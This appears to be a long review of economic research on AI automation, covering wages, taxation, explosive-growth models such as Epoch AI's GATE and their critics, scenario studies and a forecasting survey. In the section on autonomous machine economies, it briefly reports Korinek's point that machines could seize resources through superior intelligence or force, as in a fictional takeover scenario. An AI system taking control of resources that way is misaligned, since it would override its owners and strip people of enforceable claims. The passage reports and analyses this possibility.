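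Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains would take 16 to 23 doublings of computing capacity. At the recent rate for AI chips, which Trammell and Korinek put at one doubling every ten months, that would take about 14 to 19 years. The brain estimates are very uncertain, and AI doesn't need to imitate a brain to replace a worker. But they suggest that labour's share could take a long time to approach zero even after AI could do every job.

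In the model, workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before, though individuals can lose badly. If a group of workers moved to a no-AGI zone, the reverse of the zones in AI 2027, and produced everything by the old methods, they would earn what they earned before AGI. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, a competitive economy would already produce that way.

The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the no-AGI zone would have to outbid robots for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but adds that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other fixed resources would still rise. This protects landowners, but a renter with no savings could lose as much as the landlord gains.

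In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already benefit from a good deal of automation and could lose when the remaining work is automated. They also worry that owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

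### Services that people want from people

Some human work might keep its value because a person does it. Imas calls this kind of work the relational sector. It includes performers, and doctors who deliver a diagnosis and support the patient after AI has done the rest of the job.

Imas describes an experiment in which participants bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more highly if a person, rather than AI, had made it. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas interprets this as evidence that buyers wanted a connection with the artist. However, the experiment tested only one product, and he acknowledges that economists lack the data to say in how many jobs buyers value such a connection.

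In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for almost any lack of human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked that touch. His argument seems right for medicine but less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computers could replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what the audience pays for. If no machine is an acceptable substitute, Restrepo's limit on wages no longer applies.

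Such services could become a large part of the economy if people quickly had as many machine-made goods as they wanted. They would then spend most of any extra income on each other, and labour's share could even rise. Trammell thinks this is possible but unlikely, because machines would also make new kinds of goods. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, he imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who might have predicted that automation would give people enough yurts and yogurt and leave them only singers to spend money on. People instead found many new things to buy, and singers still earn a negligible share of income.

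Human services can still provide good wages when they make up a small share of spending. If people spend 10% of their income on them, and the share falls to 2% as income rises tenfold, spending on human services doubles. But Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), a podcast interview with Korinek, includes the caution that in the long run, the economy produces what people with income want to buy. A million households with moderate investments might hire far more teachers and carers than five extremely rich people would.

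### Who owns and taxes the zone

Machines could let an economy support more people even when land is scarce. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, models people and machines that do the same work and share one fixed resource. If the resource earns 5% of income, adding machines can support a larger human population once a machine produces about 5% more than a person for each unit of upkeep. If the resource earns 30%, the machine must produce 43% more. Good robots would probably meet either condition, but the people would survive only if they received the output left over after the machines' upkeep.

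People could receive income from an automated zone as owners. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation could cause wages to collapse while most people became much better off, because wages are only one source of income. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The argument is sound for people with investments, but someone with no savings would need help from relatives, charity or the government.

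Taxing the zone is the obvious solution, though governments would have to change how they raise money. According to a summary of a talk by Korinek, *The economics of transformative AI*, the present tax system is based on the assumption that people earn labour income. Trammell suggests that full automation could lead to enough redistribution to reduce inequality, since heavy taxes can discourage people from working but have no such effect on robots.

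Taxes could still slow the zone's growth by reducing what its owners reinvest. Suppose a zone starts with $1 trillion of machines. Each year, the machines produce 1.05 times their own value, and 5% of them wear out. The owners reinvest everything left after tax, and the government gives the tax revenue to people to spend.

| Tax on output | Growth a year | Revenue in the first year | Yearly revenue after ten years |
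|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| 10% | 90% | $105 billion | $63 trillion |
| 50% | 48% | $525 billion | $26 trillion |

The 50% tax raises more than the 10% tax for the first seven years, and less after that. A government with many unemployed voters might therefore choose the higher rate, even though the lower one would eventually raise much more. The later figures are too high, because prices would fall as the zone's output grew.

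Taxes and dividends also benefit only the people entitled to them. Plan A's citizen's dividend pays Americans far more than anyone else, and a country without a zone might benefit only through its exports. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) includes a regular subsistence income and property rights reserved for people among the options. Reserving farmland, for example, would prevent the outcome in the last row of the meals table by keeping robots from bidding up the price of food, but it would leave the zone less room to expand.

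### When the zone would stop needing trade

An autonomous zone would stop needing human labour and products once it could make everything it used at least as cheaply as people could. Human inputs could become less important long before that. If people supply a tenth of the zone's inputs at first and their sales to it grow 2.5% a year, while the zone doubles in size every year, they supply about 0.35% of its inputs after five years and 0.01% after ten.

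Land and minerals would remain useful much longer. The zone would need to keep buying or renting them until it had enough of its own or could expand somewhere nobody owned, such as space. It would also need governments' permission for as long as they could enforce their laws.

Darden School of Business quotes Korinek's view that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. Patel describes the same economy as a closed loop in which machines build factories and do research for each other, with no need for human services such as a barista's. Such a loop could run without people, but if people owned the zone, they would still want houses, medicine and holidays, so it would keep sending them goods even after it no longer needed anything from them.

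Those deliveries would depend on property rights. Korinek notes that machines could also gain control of resources through superior intelligence or force rather than through the market, as they do in AI 2027's race ending. A zone that needs imports has a reason to keep its suppliers willing to trade. Once it no longer needs imports, people's income depends on whether they can still enforce their claims to its output.

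## Growth models with full automation: Epoch AI's GATE and its critics

Growth theorists can state fairly exactly the conditions under which an economy without human labour could grow ten times faster than today's. Machines must be cheap compared with what they produce, owners must reinvest enough, and no large part of production can still depend on people. If machines also do the research, growth can keep accelerating. Epoch AI's GATE model combines automation, investment and research on AI, and in its default run the world economy grows 23% in 2027.

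### Machines that do the work

When machines do all the work, the growth equation from the first section gives a constant growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap the machines must be for that rate to be explosive. In their model, an economy can spend on equipment or on digital workers, and each digital worker does an average person's job. If a digital worker costs c and the economy reinvests a share s of its output, growth exceeds 30% a year when

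c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000, the price of enough computing hardware to match a human brain. The economy then has to reinvest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. But this estimate doesn't include robots for physical work. If each digital worker also needs a fifth of a $100,000 robot, because one robot can work as many hours as five people, c rises to $35,000 and the required share to 36%. If c were $150,000, the economy would have to reinvest all its output.

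Robin Hanson built an early model of this kind in 2001. In this model, firms first use intelligent machines only where the machines have the greatest advantage over people, and later for most jobs. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, so the doubling time falls from 16 years to two. That is far slower than the doublings of one to two weeks he had extrapolated from past eras, but unlike the extrapolation, the model includes a mechanism that would make growth speed up.

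This can happen even if robots don't become cheaper. Trammell and Korinek develop Hanson's idea that rising wages eventually make even expensive robots profitable. If equipment earns a third of income, firms start building robots once a robot that replaces one worker costs less than twice the value of the equipment each worker uses. The world has about $125,000 of capital per worker, so the threshold today would be around $250,000. The threshold rises as the economy accumulates capital.

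Automation could also be limited to the factories that make machines, while making consumer goods still requires human labor. In one version, consumption grows at about a third of the rate of capital. If the stock of machines doubled every year, consumption would grow 26% a year.

### Machines that find the ideas

Growth can accelerate if machines also do research. In a simplified version of Trammell and Korinek's model,

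output = A × K^α

growth rate of A ∝ K^λ / A^β.

A is the level of technology and K is capital, which now does the research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If capital grows in step with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation shows that technology speeds up its own growth when

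α + λ/β > 1.

The first term is the return to adding capital in production, and the second is the return to adding research. Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that λ/β is about 0.32 for the US economy.

| What machines do | α | λ/β | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Research only, with higher returns | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Research and production, land earns 5% of income | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
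| Research and production, land earns 30% of income | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.02 |

The higher estimate in the second row allows for a decline in average researcher ability as more people entered the profession. AI companies could avoid that decline by copying their best model. Even so, automating research alone would not quite meet the condition, though automating production as well would meet it comfortably unless land became much more important than it is today.

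With λ at 1, β at 3 and α at 0.95, each doubling of output takes a little over half as long as the last. If the first took ten years, output would double infinitely many times within about 22 years. Capital could not keep up with output growing that fast, so the formula must stop holding well before then.

Automating research could still cause a temporary surge if the sum stayed below one. Trammell and Korinek estimate that software as efficient as the brain would let the Nvidia chips of early 2026 run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Returns are also higher in the fields that matter most to AI, with λ/β about 5 for semiconductors and above one for software. But if some experiments have to wait for the results of others, extra researchers eventually stop helping. Firms might also invest less in research if rivals could overtake each invention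 almost immediately.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson's 2021 study estimates a 30% chance of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both numbers are judgements about whether these models apply, since the models don't produce probabilities.

### When one task stays human

The strongest economic argument against explosive growth is that some tasks will remain human and hold back everything else. Suppose a product requires equal amounts of design and assembly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Output is then

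2 / (1/design + 1/assembly).

With one unit each of design and assembly, output is one. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold improvement gives 1.98, and unlimited design gives 2, so any further growth has to come from assembly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become unlimited and free, and the elasticity σ is below one, output rises by a factor of

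(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited free cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19%.

These figures assume that displaced workers do no other work. If they instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, and people did all the tasks before automation, output rises by a further factor of 1 / (1 − s). The table compares Jones and Tonetti's elasticity with GATE's default of 0.61.

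| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers idle | σ = 0.61, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 1,200 | 119,000 |

An elasticity of substitution between tasks below one always caps output as long as some task stays human, but depending on the elasticity, the cap can be low or too high to matter. With 95% of tasks automated, it ranges from less than four times today's output to 2,000 times. A cap of 72 times today's output would allow 16 years of growth at 30% a year.

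Weak links also explain how automation can continue for centuries without explosive growth. In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which Trammell and Korinek simplify, output grows steadily if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The growth rate is that fraction divided by 1 − σ. At GATE's elasticity, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year produces growth of 2.5%. For output to grow 30% a year for a decade, machines would have to take over at least 64% of the tasks people now do at GATE's elasticity, and at least 84% at Jones and Tonetti's. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links have been eliminated.

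In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and machines eventually take over every task, growth becomes explosive and income becomes infinite around 2060. According to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, growth in his fastest scenario is 13% in 2040. The reply's author predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because they expect automation to happen sooner.

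These dates could easily change. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay published 18 days before the latest version of their paper, quotes 4% extra output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. Using its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the automation rate from ChatGPT's answers is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The forecasts depend on these measurements, though the weak-link argument doesn't.

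Current data show no sign of an approaching growth explosion. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed several tests, including whether growth is rising, whether capital's share of income is rising quickly and whether computers make up a rapidly growing share of capital. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the data to 2025 doesn't change his negative conclusion. They add that these statistics might give very little warning if AI automates research first, so the tests are a better guide to the present than to the next decade.

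### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which investment increases computing power, computing power increases automation, and automation increases output and further investment. Epoch AI lets anyone change the assumptions and rerun the model online.

The first module converts money into effective compute, the number of operations chips perform, adjusted for better software. Software improvements help every existing chip at once, but hardware improvements help only new ones. Research can make hardware up to 100,000 times as efficient and software up to 10,000 times, with progress slowing as each nears its limit. About 30% of chips fail or become obsolete every year.

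Buying chips quickly is very expensive, because chip plants take around two years to build and need specialised suppliers. If Q is the existing stock of computing, H is the computing a dollar normally buys and I is the value of the added chips at normal prices, the total cost is

Q / (8H) × [(1 + 2HI/Q)^4 − 1].

At GATE's starting values, spending $200 billion in a year increases the stock of computing by about 130%. Spending a hundred times as much, $20 trillion, increases it by about 510%, which is only about four times as much growth.

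The second module converts compute into automation. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That share begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 10^30.5 operations, and each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Running a model for longer can partly replace training, so AI can start automating new tasks with a training run about 200 times larger than the biggest of early 2025.

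Once AI has enough training for a task, it does the task very cheaply. At starting prices, replacing one worker takes $1 million of chips for the hardest tasks, but only about 50 cents' worth for a task 30% of the way up the difficulty scale. Labour is therefore close to unlimited for the first tasks that AI takes over, as in Jones and Tonetti's formula.

The third module produces output from equipment and labour, with default exponents of 0.35 and 0.65. An imaginary planner divides that output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary equipment to maximise the total value of people's consumption over time. The planner values consumption a year from now about 5% less than consumption today.

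Ordinary equipment also becomes more expensive when the planner buys it quickly. An economy that starts with $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of yearly output could increase its capital by only about 16% in the first year, even if it consumed nothing. Most of the early growth must therefore come from digital workers.

### The default run and what happened

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. In the model, growth then exceeds 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks and passes 30% when it can do roughly 50% to 70%.

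The table gives a rough idea of why growth rises so early. It shows the growth from raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30%, assuming that digital workers are unlimited, displaced workers move to other tasks, and equipment stays the same.

| Time taken | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23% a year | 12% a year |
| 10 years | 4.2% a year | 2.4% a year |
| 20 years | 2.1% a year | 1.2% a year |

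The first figure happens to match GATE's 23%, although GATE includes much more than this calculation. Halving the elasticity roughly halves growth, while automating over ten years instead of two reduces it by about four fifths. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as the strength of the weak links, and Jones and Tonetti disagree with Epoch AI about both.

Speed in turn depends on how much compute full automation needs, which nobody knows. GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. At the top of that range, AI needs 100 times as much compute as in the default to start on new tasks and 30,000 times as much to finish.

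The real economy has not followed the default run. The run's $25 trillion investment was over 100 times GATE's starting level of $200 billion. Forecasts for world growth in 2026 are 2.5% to 3.1%, so growth would have to rise seven- to ninefold within a year to reach 23% in 2027.

Epoch AI never expected that figure to be right. Potlogea and Ho called it "extremely unlikely" in June 2025, and Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions. The default run's failure is good evidence that its planner invests far too much too soon. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the economy would grow once AI could do half of all tasks, because the world has not reached that point.

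Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), put growth during automation at between 2 and 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI's current overview, *Economic impact of AI*, still finds strong arguments for transformative effects but calls their size and timing "uncertain". GATE remains a reference point for fast scenarios. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for example, lists it among the benchmarks for an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

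Korinek and Suh's model, which also links compute to automation, gives a somewhat lower figure. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), growth rises to about 18% a year if full automation takes 20 years. Korinek and Suh also find that machines can start to drive growth before they can do every task, if automation outpaces the supply of capital. There are then too few machines to do all the tasks they could, so people and machines do the same tasks and each extra machine replaces a person.

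### Adding obstacles to GATE

Epoch AI built three optional obstacles into GATE. The first reduces research spending, because inventors capture only part of the value of their discoveries. The second makes investors uncertain whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from changing tasks.

With the first two obstacles, AI investment in the first year falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual share. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that explosive growth is more robust than they had expected. They find it hard to defend near-certainty in either direction, such as putting the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%.

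The tests support that conclusion only within GATE's basic structure. In every version, AI eventually becomes able to do all work, and the obstacles mainly change how quickly and smoothly that happens. Someone who doubts that full automation is possible, or expects it to take a century, has no reason to change their mind because of these tests.

GATE also leaves out some reasons to expect faster growth. In the model, AI research improves chips and AI software but no other technology, which excludes the feedback between research and output described above. Growth levels off after full automation for the same reason. Some AI researchers also object that AI could improve its own software much faster than GATE allows.

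### Economists' criticisms

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of such fast growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. They argue that output would have to rise by over a fifth on average across the whole economy, including housing, cleaning and hand mining in poor countries. A few industries could grow much faster and raise the average, but as the discussion of trade showed, their falling prices would reduce their weight in the total.

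Benzell and Fradkin also object that GATE uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks. Some tasks are optional, such as transcribing a podcast, while others are essential, such as the cutting in a haircut. They also see little justification for the assumed link between compute and automation, or for the claim that AI can already do 10% of tasks. Fradkin concedes that macroeconomists often use a single elasticity, but the choice matters more here because a modest change in that number moves the ceiling on output a long way, as the table of weak links shows.

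The economist Ben Golub admires the model but doubts that the elasticity would stay fixed. An AI that now makes an experienced lawyer more productive by doing routine work might later manage or replace the lawyer. Tasks could therefore become easier or harder to substitute during the transition. Golub also wants a fuller discussion of new tasks for people. Trammell and Korinek partly address this when they argue that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that match all of them could do the new tasks too.

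GATE also assumes that extra workers can use existing equipment productively. With its default exponents, ten times as much labour produces 4.5 times as much output from the same buildings and machines. That is plausible for a software company but not for a steel mill or a railway that already runs around the clock. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, compared with 1 in GATE. A lower elasticity would mean that equipment limits output much more in the first few years.

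GATE's lack of robots makes this problem worse. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE lets AI without a body replace people in all work, including physical work, which in practice would require more equipment. Binder's model of the transition, by contrast, assumes capable AI from the start and finds that industry still needs years to expand. A model that combined GATE's account of computing with Binder's account of industry would almost certainly show growth accelerating later than in GATE's default run.

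### Regulation, leisure and data

*On not feeling the AGI* argues that GATE leaves out the most important near-term question, which is how far regulation, law and social resistance will slow the use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think this would require lasting cooperation between countries, because the rewards for using AI are large and the cost of training it keeps falling. The robot cap in Plan A is an example of cooperation on that scale.

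Less ambitious rules could also limit growth. A law that reserved certain jobs for people, such as judging court cases, would deliberately create a weak link. If such laws covered 5% of all work and everyone else moved into those jobs, output could still rise at least 72-fold. If most people could not do the reserved jobs, the limit might be as low as 3.6-fold. Rules that reserve work for licensed specialists could therefore restrict growth much more than rules that only require a person.

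People may also choose to work less as they become richer, which GATE leaves out. This would have no effect on production once machines did everything, but before then it would reduce the supply of the work that limits output. If people cut their hours by 2% a year, growth would be about two percentage points lower. That would offset most of today's growth but hardly matter to an economy growing 30% a year.

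A shortage of data could delay automation further. GATE's developers acknowledge that they ignore the cost of collecting data, which may be especially high for physical work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research might depend on information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job. In that case, millions of virtual researchers would run out of useful information while the economy was still growing 3% a year.

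But data could also drive growth, because a larger economy generates more data, which helps firms automate more tasks and enlarges the economy again. Jones and Tonetti mention a model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) in which data drives automation. If data replaces computing as the main input to research and grows in proportion to output, the earlier condition still applies, and growth accelerates without limit if α + λ/β exceeds one. The main difference is that data would initially grow much more slowly than computing power. The computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling every ten months, while an economy growing 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double the data it produces annually.

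## Economists' slower projections: two scenario models and a survey

Some of the economists who worked out how automation could make growth explosive have also published much slower projections. Korinek and Jones co-wrote Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* with three others, and growth in its scenarios reaches at most 15% a year by 2030. Trammell helped run a survey in which economists expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s even if AI overtakes people at most tasks. A simulation study from the research organisation RAND gives results between these two. The numbers are lower partly because these studies address different questions from the faster projections, and partly because they make different assumptions about how people would use the machines.

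### From AI's abilities to GDP

In Anthropic's model, the economy's output comes from many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, so tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from those that improve quickly. AI can affect only the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers. Three numbers determine the productivity gain: the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much each use saves.

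In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks, and people use it 40% of the time. It therefore performs 12% of all work, or helps someone perform it. Each use lowers costs by 0.45 in natural logarithms, which makes the work about 57% more productive. Labour earns 60% of income, so productivity across the economy rises by roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%.

GDP rises by more than that, because AI that replaces workers also makes investment more profitable and so attracts more capital. The table gives the inputs and results for the start of 2030.

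| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
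| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work, which is equivalent to almost half of today's cognitive work. Productivity rises 13%, and most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would have been. The growth figures are continuous rates, so 15.4% equals ordinary growth of 16.6% a year, which doubles the economy every 4.5 years.

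All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. Over three and a half years, that share would have to triple in the modest scenario, grow ninefold in the substantial one and grow 21-fold in the extreme one. The starting figure is probably low because it relies on late-2025 data about how people used a single AI model, Claude, and counts assistance as half a use. Anthropic doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They barely differ before 2028, so current economic data can't rule any of them out.

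### Where the unemployment comes from

Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other kinds of work, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In the model, an hour spent looking for work in the other group of occupations normally counts for 17% as much as an hour spent looking in one's own. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4%. Wages in cognitive jobs also fall slowly. Each year they close half the gap between their current level and the level at which everyone would find work. By 2030, almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

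That figure is much less certain than the GDP forecast. If wages adjusted immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive workers' unemployment rate would reach 24%. GDP would be 29% to 37% higher in either case.

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly all of the increase in GDP. Manual workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Anthropic calculates that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the cognitive workers' income, and notes that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. The manual workers' gain depends on the absence of capable robots, which would compete with the electricians and builders whose wages rise.

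### Why 15% growth does not become an explosion

The model's most important omission is robots, and this is the main reason it stops at 2030. Without robots, automation can only raise output to a ceiling. If AI took over all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's productivity gain, created no new tasks for people, and every displaced worker found another job, output under the paper's equations would be about 2.4 times its level without AI. An economy that kept growing as fast as the extreme scenario does in 2030 would reach that ceiling in less than five years. Better AI or more plentiful capital would raise the ceiling, but the 15% growth rate would still mostly measure how quickly the economy moves from one level of output to another.

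The model also rules out the feedback between research and automation that can make growth accelerate. Research spending follows the same path as a share of GDP with or without AI, so AI raises it only in proportion to GDP, and new ideas don't help to automate anything. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. The paper describes this estimate as a likely lower bound. Korinek has also written a paper with Davidson and others in which automated research does produce explosive growth, so the low figure reflects this model's structure and short horizon, not a settled view that AI would do little for research.

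This economy is still far from autonomous, as its returns on capital show. In the extreme scenario, investors earn 8.3% a year after depreciation, up from 6.5%. Binder estimates that capital in a fully automated economy could reproduce itself at 59% a year. Capital is also fairly slow to expand in Anthropic's model, with the stock growing 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. But even if investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher than without AI, instead of 32%. Most of the difference from the faster projections must therefore come from the work that still needs people.

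### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, does allow machines to replace everyone. The RAND study compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes researchers more productive but can't work without people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job in production or research, and firms get more of them by buying computing power. Output in the two worlds is

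Tool World: K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

Agent World: K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, A is technology, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Computing power becomes 15% cheaper every year until its price has fallen 99%. At some point between 2026 and 2030, agents also become able to copy themselves, which makes their number rise faster as computing gets cheaper. Human and AI researchers improve technology, but each advance makes the next one harder to find.

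Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, each time drawing different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Annual growth is therefore 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. The average exceeds the median because growth becomes explosive in a few runs. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because Agent World has too few agents or they aren't productive enough.

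### Why replacing every worker adds so little

Physical work does not limit growth in Agent World, because Sytsma assumes that the agents come with whatever robot hardware they need and get cheaper along with computing power. The assumption about price is optimistic for machines made of motors and gears.

In many runs there are few agents. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to replace a worker, so Sytsma lets the number of agents per unit of computing vary a thousandfold. The resulting AI workforce ranges from less than a tenth the size of the human workforce to thousands of times its size. This conversion rate explains more of the growth gap than any other input. The share of output invested in computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, also has a large effect.

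AI agents also need ordinary capital. Sytsma's economy invests only 20–30% of its output, while Binder's planner at first reinvests more than 70%. If 25% of output is invested, growth of 30% a year requires annual output of 1.4 times the value of capital, as in the first section. Today's annual output is only about a third of the value of capital. With Sytsma's exponents, raising it to the required level would take about nine times as much labour per unit of capital. The AI workforce, which starts from almost nothing, must therefore become far larger than the human one before growth can become explosive.

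A twenty-year average hides this slow start. An economy that grew 2% a year for fifteen years and 13% a year for the next five would average almost exactly Agent World's median growth rate. Sytsma finds a similar pattern in the runs where AI makes up at least 90% of researchers by 2045. By then, these economies are growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World, while those with AI shares below 25% gain very little. He attributes this threshold to research, since only an enormous number of AI researchers can make up for ideas getting harder to find. But runs with that many AI researchers probably also have huge numbers of AI agents in production, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

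The time horizon also changes the study's policy conclusion. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would have to offer safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for its slower growth until 2045. If the growth gap continued after that, the figure would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years, depending on the attitude to risk.

These results come from a model rather than from past growth, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely they are. Sytsma describes the productivity of AI agents and the number each unit of computing supports as "highly speculative", and the timing and speed of self-replication as "pure speculation". The 3.8-point average would have been different with other ranges. The results are better evidence that the outcome depends on the cost of an AI worker than that 5.8% is the most likely growth rate.

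### What the survey asked

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people's forecasts of the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute and economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average.

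Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and less likely to be American than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers. This changed the growth forecasts only slightly. Most of the economists who responded study growth, technology or AI, and only two belonged to the group of especially well-known economists.

Each participant judged how likely three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 were, and forecast the economy under each.

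| Scenario | Software and research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all programming jobs that take five days | They do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance programmers and shortens years of research to months or days | They can help in any home or factory in the world | 14% |

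AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The researchers also told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do and that regulation or practical problems might delay its use.

The rapid scenario comes close to assuming full physical automation. AI surpasses people at most, but not all, physical and cognitive tasks, and a robot that can "assist" in a factory might still need people there. The description also doesn't specify how many robots exist.

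### What the respondents expect

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | Range for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

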